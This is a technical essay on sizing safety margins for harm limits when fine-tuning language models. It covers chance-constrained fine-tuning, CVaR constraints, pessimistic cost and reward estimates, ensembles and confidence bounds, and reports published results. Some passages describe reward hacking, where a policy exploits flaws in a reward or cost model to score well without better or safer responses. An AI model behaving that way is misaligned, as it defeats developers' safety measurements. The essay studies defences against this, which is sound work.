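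The difficulty is how large $N$ has to be. An optimiser with more decision variables can fit its solution more closely to the cases it was given, so it needs more cases before success on them is good evidence of success on new ones. *Learning-based Robust Optimization* (Hong, Huang and Lam, 2017) gives the minimum for a 5% violation rate and a 5% failure probability as 181 cases for 5 decision variables, 1,237 for 50 and 2,331 for 100. $N$ also grows as the tolerated probabilities shrink. In Nemirovski and Shapiro's example, which has 200 variables and sets both probabilities at 1%, an earlier, looser formula requires 285,063 cases.

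In fine-tuning, the decision variables are the network's weights. The bound that Hong and colleagues use requires roughly $d/\alpha$ cases for $d$ variables, or 20 per variable when $\alpha$ is 5%. The 7-billion-parameter model in Safe RLHF would need about 140 billion labelled cases. Training only a small add-on with 10 million weights would still require 200 million. Even with that many cases, the guarantee wouldn't hold, because the theorem assumes a convex problem and training a neural network isn't convex.

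Hong and colleagues avoid the growth by splitting the data. They use one part to determine the shape of a set of plausible conditions and hold out the other part to determine its size. The size is a single number, so 59 held-out cases are enough however many decision variables there are. The same idea makes margins practical for language models. Developers can train the weights in any way that works, then use fresh data to check the result or adjust one number.

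### Constraints learned as quantiles

A developer can also build the margin into the learned model. Most predictive models estimate an average, so a prediction exactly at the limit leaves even odds of a violation. Alcántara and Ruiz (2022), in *On data-driven chance constraint learning for mixed-integer optimization problems*, instead train the model to predict a high quantile. If the predicted 95th percentile is below the limit, the real value should exceed it at most 5% of the time.

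Changing the training loss makes a model predict a quantile instead of the average. For the 95th percentile, let $u$ be the real value minus the prediction. The loss is $0.95\,u$ when $u$ is positive and $0.05\,|u|$ when it is negative. Predicting too low is penalized 19 times as heavily as predicting too high by the same amount, so the loss is smallest when about 5% of real values lie above the prediction. Alcántara and Ruiz apply this to linear models, decision trees and groups of trees. A tree needs only a small adjustment, in which each leaf keeps all of its training values, not just their average, and returns the quantile the user wants. Their method can also constrain CVaR, which they describe as adding an extra region of safety.

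Training a cost model this way is appealing because it would add a small margin for prompts where annotators agree and a large one where their harm ratings vary widely, whereas a fixed offset adds the same margin everywhere. But the probability here is how often the real harm of a given kind of response exceeds the predicted quantile, not the share of all the policy's responses that are harmful. The quantile is also an estimate, and it can be too low for responses unlike the training data.

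### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

Entesari and Fazlyab brought chance constraints to the fine-tuning of language models in September 2026. They address a specific danger, which is that fine-tuning on a new task can undo a model's safety training, especially if the task data contains harmful examples. Their constraint doesn't limit harm directly. It limits how much less likely the model becomes to give known safe answers. For each safety prompt $\tilde x_i$ with a safe answer $\tilde y_i$, they measure the degradation relative to the reference policy:

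$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y_i \mid \tilde x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid \tilde x_i).$$

A degradation of 0.1 means the new policy is about 10% less likely to write that answer. The chance constraint allows at most a share $\alpha$ of the safety examples to degrade by more than $\tau$.

To train with gradients, they replace the step function with the ramp $\max(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),0)$ and require its average over the examples to be at most $\alpha$. This ramp is Nemirovski and Shapiro's tightest curve with the scale fixed at $1/\beta$ instead of optimised.

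Write $g$ for the average height of the ramp minus $\alpha$, so that the surrogate constraint holds when $g \le 0$. At each step, training computes the ordinary fine-tuning direction $d$ and checks whether

$$\nabla g \cdot d \le -\kappa g.$$

If the condition holds, training uses the direction unchanged; otherwise, it subtracts the smallest multiple of $\nabla g$ that makes the condition true. Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa$ to the inverse of the learning rate. To a first approximation, a single step can then reach the limit but not cross it, and a policy already over the limit has to come back within it in one step. Safe RLHF's multiplier reacts more slowly, because it builds up only while violations continue.

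This guarantee requires exact values of $g$ and its gradient, but training estimates both from ten safety examples at a time. To allow for this minibatch noise, Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer $\rho$ to the estimated $g$, which makes the limit stricter during training. They give no rule for choosing $\rho$ and report no value for it. The settings they tuned were $\tau$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$.

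Their main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. With these numbers, the ramp simplifies:

$$\max\left(1+10(\Delta_i-0.1),\,0\right)=\max(10\,\Delta_i,\,0).$$

The surrogate is ten times the positive degradation and its average can be at most 0.05, so the average positive degradation can be at most 0.005. A policy that degrades every safety example by 0.05 never exceeds the threshold of 0.1, but its surrogate averages 0.5, ten times the limit. This is Markov's inequality again, which makes the limit stricter than necessary. Doubling $\beta$ to 20 would start the ramp at 0.05 and let that policy pass. In effect, the experiments tested a very strict limit on average degradation, where gains on some examples can't offset losses on others.

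For the tests, Entesari and Fazlyab trained three models on 5,000 safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, half harmful, for one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). The harm score is the share of 700 held-out harmful prompts for which a safety classifier gave the response a harm probability above 0.4. The table gives the range of harm scores across the three tasks, and accuracy for GSM8K only.

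| | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, reference policy | 35% | 55% | 79% |
| Harm, ordinary fine-tuning | 55–64% | 67–68% | 89–92% |
| Harm, chance constraint | 34–36% | 54–55% | 78–79% |
| Accuracy, reference policy | 17.0% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | 63.3% | 30.0% | 35.5% |
| Accuracy, chance constraint | 26.7% | 32.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept harm close to its starting level in all nine combinations of model and task. It also worked with different amounts of harmful data. On film reviews, as the harmful share rose from 5% to 50%, the smallest model's harm score rose from 31% to 34% with the constraint and from 43% to 55% without it.

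How much usefulness the constrained models lost depended on the task. On film reviews and news topics, they reached accuracies between 90% and 99%, at most about five points below ordinary fine-tuning. In mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy was less than half of what ordinary fine-tuning gave it, and slightly below the 28% it had scored before any safety training. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points for that model. Each training step took about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

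However, these reference policies gave harmful responses to between 35% and 79% of harmful prompts, and a limit on degradation relative to a reference policy doesn't require any improvement on that. Safety training had raised the harm score for two of the three models, from 43% to 55% and from 55% to 79%. All the test prompts were harmful, so these figures aren't comparable with a 5% limit on ordinary traffic. A developer who needs an absolute limit would have to start from a reference policy that already meets it.

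Even a safer reference policy may not be enough. Entesari and Fazlyab repeated the experiment with starting models from Antibody, a rival defence. The smallest model's harm score rose from 20% to between 35% and 38% under the chance constraint. They suggest that the likelihood of safe answers doesn't fully capture the added safety, and that a better reference policy probably needs a tighter $\tau$. The constraint limited degradation on fixed answers, which was only a proxy for harm, so it didn't guarantee a small change in what the model wrote. For future work, they propose applying the constraint to a reward model's scores of the policy's own responses.

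The experiments also give little evidence about whether limiting rare cases works better than limiting the average. SafeLoRA and AsFT, which have no chance constraint, held harm at roughly the same levels, although they learned less mathematics. None of the comparisons swaps the chance constraint for an average one while keeping the training method fixed. When Entesari and Fazlyab raised the risk tolerance $\alpha$ from 1% to 20%, the harm score only moved from 31.3% to 31.4%, so a developer who sets $\alpha$ to 5% in this method can't expect any particular outcome to occur 5% of the time.

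### RAD: constraining the whole cost distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) keeps Safe RLHF's reward and cost models but compares entire distributions of cost. Its method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), starts from a demanding ideal called first-order stochastic dominance. Under this ideal, the new policy's cost should be no higher than the reference policy's at any percentile, so its median and 99th-percentile responses should both be at least as safe.

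Two policies often can't be ranked this way, because each is safer in a different part of the range. RAD therefore adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a target $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\left(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q),\,0\right)dq \ge \kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$ and $w(q)$ is a weight. Equal weights stress the average. Putting all the weight on the top tenth of costs targets the CVaR of the worst 10%, and other choices lie in between.

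The formula counts improvements but ignores deteriorations. Suppose every response from the reference policy has a cost of 0, while 90% of the new policy's responses have a cost of −12 and the other 10% have a cost of +50. With equal weights, the total improvement is 10.8, which meets a target of 10 even though a tenth of the responses are far worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds in full only if no quantile gets worse. They report that such deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training.

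They trained Qwen2.5-3B using RAD with $\kappa = 10$ and seven weightings, and gave Safe RLHF a matching average limit of −10. The cost model judged 55% of responses safe before this training and 93% after Safe RLHF. RAD reached 97% with the CVaR weighting and 94% to 96% with four others that emphasise higher costs. It did worse than Safe RLHF with equal weights (92%) and with a weighting concentrated around a single quantile (88%). The CVaR version's 3% violation rate would meet a 5% limit, while Safe RLHF's 7% would not. But the cost model that judged the responses also guided the training, so these figures leave out any harm it misses.

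The CVaR version shows most clearly that the two kinds of limit can rank policies differently. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its worst tenth of responses was considerably less harmful. The CVaR version also won fewer helpfulness comparisons scored by the reward model, while four of the seven weightings roughly matched Safe RLHF.

Chittepu and colleagues got a weaker result when they tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and asked GPT-4o-mini which of two responses was less harmful. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts, lost on 25% and tied on the rest, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points across three runs. A weighting that rises exponentially with cost did better, with 28% wins and 20% losses. Equal weights lost slightly more often than they won. Emphasising the tail seems to help slightly on unfamiliar prompts.

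### Matching the limit to the harm

If the stated limit is a share of harmful responses, as in the running example, the final test has to count harmful responses, even if training used a different quantity. The developer can still train on the average score and lower the limit on that average until the count is acceptable. It doesn't matter that the average has no direct meaning, because it is only used as a control setting.

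Limiting the number of violations works poorly when some are much worse than others. A separate chance constraint can set a smaller tolerance for severe harm, but small tolerances need a lot of test data. By Hong and colleagues' figures, the 59 held-out cases needed for a 5% violation rate become 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, so 1,000 responses are too few to confirm a 0.1% rate. A CVaR limit avoids splitting harms into classes, but it depends on a cost model that scores severity correctly, and in a sample of 1,000 it averages only the 50 worst scores.

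The developer can also limit CVaR after training. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses machine ratings to choose among sampled responses, so that the CVaR of human-rated harm stays within a target. All three procedures met the target on held-out data. The system had to generate fewer responses for each answer when the machine ratings agreed more closely with human ones.

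A developer who doesn't know in advance how much weight to give rare cases can postpone the choice. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train one policy that takes the risk level as an input, so an operator can ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. The method maximises the average reward of the worst responses to each prompt but doesn't cap harm, so the developer still has to test each risk level against the harm limit.

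Limiting the rare case need not take more training data than limiting the average. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, prove this for the data used to find a high-reward policy in problems with a finite list of states and actions. They assume the ability to solve the resulting optimisation problem, which is the hard part. Their algorithm keeps a safety margin by enforcing a violation rate below the stated one, and the data needed to certify safety grows with the inverse square of that margin, as it does for ordinary sampling noise. Language models are far outside the theorem's scope.

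## Train against a pessimistic estimate where data is thin

Training relies on a cost model learned from a fixed set of labelled responses, whether the limit applies to the average or to the rare case. The model's estimates are least reliable for responses unlike the labelled ones, and training can push the policy towards those responses. A single offset works badly here because it adds the same margin to familiar and unfamiliar responses. A pessimistic estimate instead adds a larger margin where there are fewer similar labelled responses.

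The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed dataset of past actions and their results and can't try anything new. In fine-tuning, the policy generates new responses throughout training, but the harm data is still fixed if nobody labels those responses for harm.

### Errors on unseen actions stay uncorrected

An algorithm that can try actions out soon corrects its overestimates, because the policy takes the overrated action and gets a poor result, which lowers the estimate. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) point out in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline learning has no such correction, even though maximising an estimated value draws the policy towards actions whose estimates are too high.

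Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels for an ordinary style of answer that is harmful 4% of the time, and ten labels for each of 20 unusual styles, each harmful 10% of the time. An unusual style has a 35% chance of showing no harm in its ten labels, so about seven of the 20 will look safe. A policy that picks the style with the lowest observed rate of harm will almost certainly pick one of those.

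Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation, because the same data determines both the policy's choice and the error in the estimate. It is a version of the optimiser's curse from the error budget, in which the options with the least data tend to be chosen because their estimates have the largest errors.

### Subtract uncertainty from rewards and add it to costs

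The pessimistic rule moves each estimate in the unfavourable direction:

$$R_{\text{pess}} = \hat R - k\,u_R, \qquad C_{\text{pess}} = \hat C + k\,u_C.$$

Here $\hat R$ and $\hat C$ are the best guesses for a response, $u_R$ and $u_C$ are their uncertainties, and $k$ sets the degree of caution. The cost margin is $k\,u_C$. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that online algorithms usually do the opposite and add a bonus to uncertain actions, so that the policy tries them and collects data. Offline, the policy has to avoid actions that the data covers poorly, even though some of them may be excellent.

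In the example, a simple measure of uncertainty is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for a style with $n$ labels, since the standard deviation of a yes-or-no label is at most 0.5. This is 15.8 percentage points for an unusual style and 1.6 for the ordinary one. With $k=1$, an unusual style with no observed harm gets a pessimistic rate of 15.8%. The ordinary style gets 5.6% if its observed rate is also 4%, so the policy now chooses the ordinary style.

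However, 5.6% is over the 5% limit, and the true rate isn't. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes penalties based on the count alone as overly pessimistic, because they assume the largest possible variance. A penalty based on the observed variance would be 0.6 points here, and the ordinary style would pass at 4.6%. (Ten harmless labels out of ten have no variance at all, so such penalties also need a term that depends on the count.)

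### The theorem of Jin, Yang and Wang

Jin, Yang and Wang proved that this kind of caution costs little if the data covers a good policy. Their algorithm handles tasks with $H$ steps. It works backwards from the last step, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$ from the estimated value of every action, and picks the action with the highest remaining value. For a starting state $x$, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

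$$V^{\pi^*}(x)-V^{\hat\pi}(x) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1)+\dots+\Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big].$$

$V$ is the expected total reward, and $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and the action at step $h$. The average on the right is over what the best policy would do from $x$ onwards, so uncertainty in the estimates for other actions doesn't matter.

The reason is easiest to see with a single step, such as choosing one whole response to a prompt. Write $R(\pi)$, $\hat R(\pi)$ and $\Gamma(\pi)$ for the average true reward, estimated reward and penalty under a policy $\pi$. If the estimate is never wrong by more than the penalty, then

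$$R(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat R(\hat\pi)-\Gamma(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat R(\pi^*)-\Gamma(\pi^*)\;\ge\;R(\pi^*)-2\,\Gamma(\pi^*).$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest pessimistic score of any policy, including $\pi^*$. Without the penalty, $\hat\pi$ would have the highest $\hat R$ instead, and the shortfall could be as large as $\Gamma(\pi^*)+\Gamma(\hat\pi)$. $\Gamma(\hat\pi)$ can be very large when the data barely covers what $\hat\pi$ does.

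The theorem makes the strong assumption that, with probability at least $1-\xi$ for some small $\xi$ the user chooses, the penalty exceeds the estimation error for every state and action at once, including those missing from the data. Jin and colleagues construct such a penalty for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. It is large when an action's features are unlike those in the dataset. With this penalty, if the data covers the best policy well, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of recorded episodes. Jin and colleagues offer no comparable construction for a neural network that learns its own features. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), a valid penalty is also harder to design when the reward is learned from human comparisons, because errors in the learned reward carry over into planning.

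The theorem concerns rewards, but a similar argument works for a limit on cost. If $\hat C+\Gamma_C$ is never below the true cost, then any policy whose average pessimistic cost is within the limit also has a true average cost within it. However, some safe policies will fail this test, because when the estimate can be off by up to $\Gamma_C$ in either direction, the pessimistic cost can exceed the true cost by up to $2\,\Gamma_C$. In the running example, if $\Gamma_C$ averages 0.5 percentage points over a policy's responses, the policy is sure to pass only if its true rate is 4% or less.

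### CPQ and COptiDICE: pessimism about costs in control tasks

Researchers have tested pessimistic constraints mostly on simulated robots and vehicles. Xu, Zhan and Zhu's method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. A separate network learns what the actions in the dataset look like and flags actions that don't resemble them. CPQ pushes the estimated cost of flagged actions towards 1.5 times the limit. When it calculates long-term reward, it assigns a value of zero to any next action whose estimated cost is over the limit. It also trains two reward estimators and uses the lower of their estimates, so it is pessimistic about both reward and cost.

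Raising the cost estimates for unfamiliar actions also raises them for familiar actions near the edge of the data. In preliminary experiments, Xu, Zhan and Zhu found that a Lagrange multiplier, which Safe RLHF uses to enforce the limit, didn't work well with these distorted estimates. CPQ therefore uses the cost estimate only to sort actions into allowed and forbidden. A developer who adds pessimism to a multiplier method should check for the same problem.

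*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains that a reward estimate can be useful if it ranks actions in roughly the right order, but a cost estimate must also have the right level because the algorithm compares it directly with the limit. The algorithm estimates a new policy's cost by reweighting the dataset to look like that policy's behaviour. It then searches similar weightings for the one that gives the highest cost, and applies the limit to that cost. A setting $\epsilon$ caps how far the weighting may move, so a larger $\epsilon$ gives a larger margin.

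COptiDICE was tested on 10,000 randomly generated small problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the data came from a policy with a cost of 0.09, methods that stayed close to the data violated the limit less often than one that didn't, but staying close didn't ensure compliance. When the data came from a policy with a cost of 0.11, COptiDICE generally met the limit, while all the rival methods violated it severely. In exchange, COptiDICE earned less reward when the dataset was very small.

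Both methods did much worse on a broader benchmark. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a collection of datasets for 38 tasks. On the 23 tasks in the main comparison, CPQ kept its average cost below the limit on 11 and COptiDICE on seven. Imitating the safe examples in the data kept it below the limit on 19, although it earned modest rewards. CPQ was too lax on some tasks and too cautious on others. Its cost was about ten times the limit or more on two tasks with a simulated car, while on driving tasks it had almost no cost but earned less reward than the worst episodes in the data.

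Neither method has done well in later tests. In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), COptiDICE met the limit on two tasks and CPQ on 14, while the paper's new method met it on 36. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also reports that neither has performed strongly, and that CPQ's formulation makes training unstable. The method it proposes was less sensitive to a poor cost estimate. Violations rose slightly when the cost estimator's training was stopped after only 20% of the steps.

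*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) explains that DSRL limits the average cost per episode, so even a method that passes can far exceed the limit in some episodes. The DSRL results don't contradict the theory, which guarantees safety only if the uncertainty measure is valid, but they suggest that the measures in CPQ and COptiDICE often weren't valid.

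### A worked margin from five cost models

For neural networks, the usual substitute for a proven penalty is an ensemble. The developer trains several cost models that differ in their random starting weights or training data, and uses their disagreement about a response to measure uncertainty. The pessimistic cost is the average score plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

Take two responses on Safe RLHF's scale, where scores above 0 mean unsafe, and use two standard deviations as the margin.

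| | Scores from five cost models | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus two | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | −1.2, −1.1, −1.3, −1.0, −1.4 | −1.2 | 0.16 | −0.9 | Accept |
| Response B | −3.0, −2.0, −4.5, 0.5, −1.0 | −2.0 | 1.90 | +1.8 | Reject |

The models' scores for response B vary widely, and one model scores it as unsafe, although B has the lower average and would rank as safer on that alone. The margin is 0.3 points for A and 3.8 for B. A fixed offset of 3 would put A at +1.8 and B at +1.0, which rejects both and still ranks B as safer.

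Five models give only a rough estimate of the spread. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the relative error of a variance estimated from five models at about 71%. The result for B is also higher than any of the five scores. A developer who finds that too high can use the highest score instead, which is −1.0 for A and +0.5 for B. This leads to the same decisions.

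### The margin vanishes when all five share a mistake

Suppose response A is harmful, with a true cost of +1.8. Annotators tended to miss this kind of harm, and all five models learned from their labels, so each model scores it about three points too low. These are the same scores as in the table, so response A is still accepted. The standard deviation measures how much the models differ, so an error they all share shifts the average but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If the five scores were identical, the margin would be zero, no matter how wrong they were.

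Partly shared errors are more likely, and they can also make the margin too small. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The expected variance between the models is then $(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$, while the variance of the error in the average of the five models is $\rho\,\sigma^2+(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2/5$. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation between the models' scores is typically about $0.32\,\sigma$, so two standard deviations give a margin of $0.63\,\sigma$. The error in the average has a larger standard deviation of $0.96\,\sigma$, so if the errors are normal, the true cost exceeds the pessimistic estimate about a quarter of the time. With independent errors, the same rule would give a margin of about 4.5 standard errors, far more than most developers need.

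So "two standard deviations" doesn't correspond to a fixed level of safety. Adding more models trained on the same labels doesn't fix this. Training each model on a separate part of the data makes their sampling errors more independent, but it doesn't help if the annotators all followed the same flawed instructions. A developer can find shared mistakes only by having different annotators, or the same ones with better instructions, check responses that the whole ensemble passed.

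### Evidence from language models concerns rewards

The language model experiments in this part all make rewards pessimistic. They measure whether responses improve, and none tests a limit on harm.

The first work on this approach used reward model ensembles. Coste and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues recount that the pessimistic methods reduced reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without writing better responses. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions but noted that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same way. They also found that taking the lowest score can work worse than averaging when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

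Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are versions of one formula. Suppose an adversary may shift the distribution of plausible rewards downwards but pays a price for moving it, set by a coefficient $\beta$. If the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the worst case is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the plain average. In the general formula, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score in the ensemble. This method replaces a hand-picked multiple with a principled one, but only if the variance reflects how wrong the model might be. The paper is theoretical and reports no training runs.

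*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes PET, a method that fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to be pessimistic without using an ensemble. At each step, a base policy writes 64 responses to a prompt, and training lowers the score of the highest-scoring one relative to a response from the reference policy. A second term keeps the reward model consistent with the human preference data, so a score can fall a long way only where the data doesn't support it.

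They tested PET on summaries of online posts, using models with a billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often each policy's summary beat one written by a person. Policies trained by reinforcement learning gave these win rates, with and without the usual KL penalty for drifting from the reference policy:

| | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% |
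| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, while training against the pessimistic one didn't. This is good evidence that PET removed errors the policy would otherwise have exploited. The evidence that PET produces better policies is weaker, since its 40.8% is barely above the standard recipe's 40.2%. PET's accompanying theorem is similar in form to Jin, Yang and Wang's: it guarantees that the learned policy is nearly as good as any policy of a certain type that the data covers. The theorem assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, so it gives no protection against a kind of quality or harm that the model can't represent.

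A related approach builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method that splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the model on each. PEPO gives a response a high probability only if every one of the resulting models does.

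Their theory makes the coverage requirement precise. For a good policy $\pi^*$, the amount of data needed grows with

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. If the good policy gives some answer half the time and the dataset contains it 1% of the time, that answer alone contributes 25. The guarantee for ordinary DPO depends on the largest value of this quantity over all possible policies. A policy that always wrote a one-in-a-million response would push that to a million. The proof for PEPO covers only a finite list of prompts and responses.

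In the experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At its best, PEPO won 76% of comparisons with a Llama model and 87% with a Mistral model. Two other pessimistic variants of DPO reached 70% to 71% with Llama and 72% to 83% with Mistral. Two or three ensemble members were enough. With the two 7-billion-parameter models, adding more made the results worse because each member had less data to learn from.

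The method of Liu and colleagues from the error budget chooses responses by the lower end of a confidence interval, and its guarantee also depends on how well the data covers the best responses. The interval widens when a response's features are unlike those in the training data, much like the penalty of Jin and colleagues. Liu and colleagues took the features from a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Barla and colleagues doubt that penalties of this type offer guidance for modern language models.

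### The KL penalty as a crude margin

Most developers already use a form of pessimism without calling it that. The KL penalty replaces the reward for a response with

$$\hat R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The logarithm's average over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. If the reward and cost models were trained on responses similar to the reference policy's, this distance is a rough guide to how uncertain they are. In the table of PET results, the KL penalty alone raised the win rate from 7.2% to 40.2%.

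The KL penalty is crude because it depends only on how much more likely a response has become. A response that is now 100 times as likely gets a penalty of $4.6\,\beta$, whether the training labels include thousands like it or none. The penalty can therefore be too weak for a small change that exploits a flaw in the cost model, and too strong for a large change that the data supports. PET's best policy had a KL divergence of 114, about ten times that of the policies trained with the penalty, and its summaries were at least as good.

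The KL penalty has another weakness as a margin on harm, because it pulls the policy towards the reference policy, which may itself be over the limit. The methods compared with COptiDICE failed in this situation, when the data came from a policy with a cost of 0.11.

Even a reference policy under the limit helps less than one might hope. Suppose it has a true violation rate of 3.5%. The new policy's rate can reach 5% with a KL divergence of only

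$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.035}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.965}\approx 0.003,$$

if all of the change goes towards harm. The KL-penalised policies in the PET experiments had divergences of 9.2 and 11.6, more than 3,000 times as much. Most of a policy's movement presumably has nothing to do with harm, so this doesn't mean that such policies are unsafe. It means that a KL divergence of ordinary size can't serve as proof that a harm limit holds. (Limits on how much more likely each single response may become are stricter, and a later section covers them.)

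### Pessimism about reward and cost adds up

A developer can apply pessimism to the reward, the cost or both. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, training on both pessimistic estimates maximises

$$\hat R-\lambda\hat C-k\,(u_R+\lambda u_C).$$

Pessimistic estimates penalize an unfamiliar response twice, once because it may be less helpful than it looks and once because it may be more harmful. Refusals are short and similar to one another, so both models usually have enough data to score them reliably, and the penalties are very small.

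Suppose a helpful answer has an estimated reward of 5 and an estimated cost of −2, each with an uncertainty of 1. A refusal has a reward of 2 and a cost of −3, each with an uncertainty of 0.2. With $\lambda=1$ and $k=2$, the total scores are as follows.

| | No pessimism | Cost only | Reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Refusal | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

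Either kind of pessimism alone still favours the helpful answer, but the two together favour the refusal.

The PET results show such compounding, though only for rewards. Adding the KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. CPQ's near-zero costs and very low rewards on the driving tasks fit the same pattern, but the benchmark didn't test the two kinds of pessimism separately.

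For a harm limit, pessimism about cost matters most, because overestimating the reward can waste training but doesn't by itself make the cost estimate wrong. A developer can therefore start with a pessimistic cost and the usual KL penalty, and add a pessimistic reward only if the responses show signs of reward hacking. Hahami and colleagues' formula supports treating the KL penalty as part of the same allowance for uncertainty. It uses one $\beta$ to set both the KL penalty and the deduction for uncertainty, so a stronger penalty comes with a smaller deduction.

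## Size the margin with confidence bounds and test the trained model

Pessimism during training makes a safe policy more likely, but it doesn't prove that the finished policy is safe, because the uncertainty estimates can be wrong. To test the finished policy, the developer needs to sample fresh responses from it, count the harmful ones, and use that count to compute an upper confidence bound on the true rate of harmful responses. The method used to compute the bound has at most a small probability $\delta$ of putting it below the true rate. The margin is the upper bound minus the observed rate.

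In the running example, with $\delta$ at 5%, three standard bounds give different ceilings for the same 35 harmful responses in 1,000, and only one ceiling is under the 5% limit. The calculations assume that people labelled the responses. If a judge labelled them, the ceiling applies to the rate at which the judge flags responses and still needs the correction from the error budget.

### Three bounds for the same 35 responses

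Hoeffding's inequality (1963) needs only costs that stay within a known range, from $a$ to $b$. Write $\mu$ for the true average cost and $\bar Z$ for the average over $n$ independent responses. Hoeffding showed that a single cost $Z$ in this range satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{s(\mu-Z)}\right]\le e^{s^2(b-a)^2/8}$$

for any $s>0$. Multiplying this over the $n$ responses and applying Markov's inequality gives

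$$\Pr(\mu-\bar Z\ge m)\le e^{-snm+ns^2(b-a)^2/8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $s=4m/(b-a)^2$, where it equals $e^{-2nm^2/(b-a)^2}$. Setting that equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the margin:

$$m=(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For yes-or-no labels the range is 1, so the margin is $\sqrt{\ln 20/2000}$, or 3.9 percentage points. The ceiling is 7.4%, so the policy fails.

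Hoeffding's formula doesn't use the observed rate, so the margin would be 3.9 points whether 35 or 500 responses were harmful. The formula allows for the largest possible standard deviation, 0.5, but at a rate of 3.5% the standard deviation is only 0.18.

The empirical Bernstein bound makes use of this by measuring the variance $V$ in the sample:

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

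The first term is 1.6 points. The second is 0.9 points and accounts for the risk that the sample understates the variance. Added before rounding, they come to 2.4 points, which puts the upper bound at 5.9%, so the policy still fails.

The exact binomial bound uses the fact that a count of independent yes-or-no outcomes with the same probability follows a binomial distribution. It asks how high the true rate $U$ could be before a count of 35 or fewer became a 5% event:

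$$\sum_{i=0}^{35}\binom{1000}{i}U^i(1-U)^{1000-i}=0.05.$$

The solution is about 4.6%. The margin is 1.1 points, and the policy passes.

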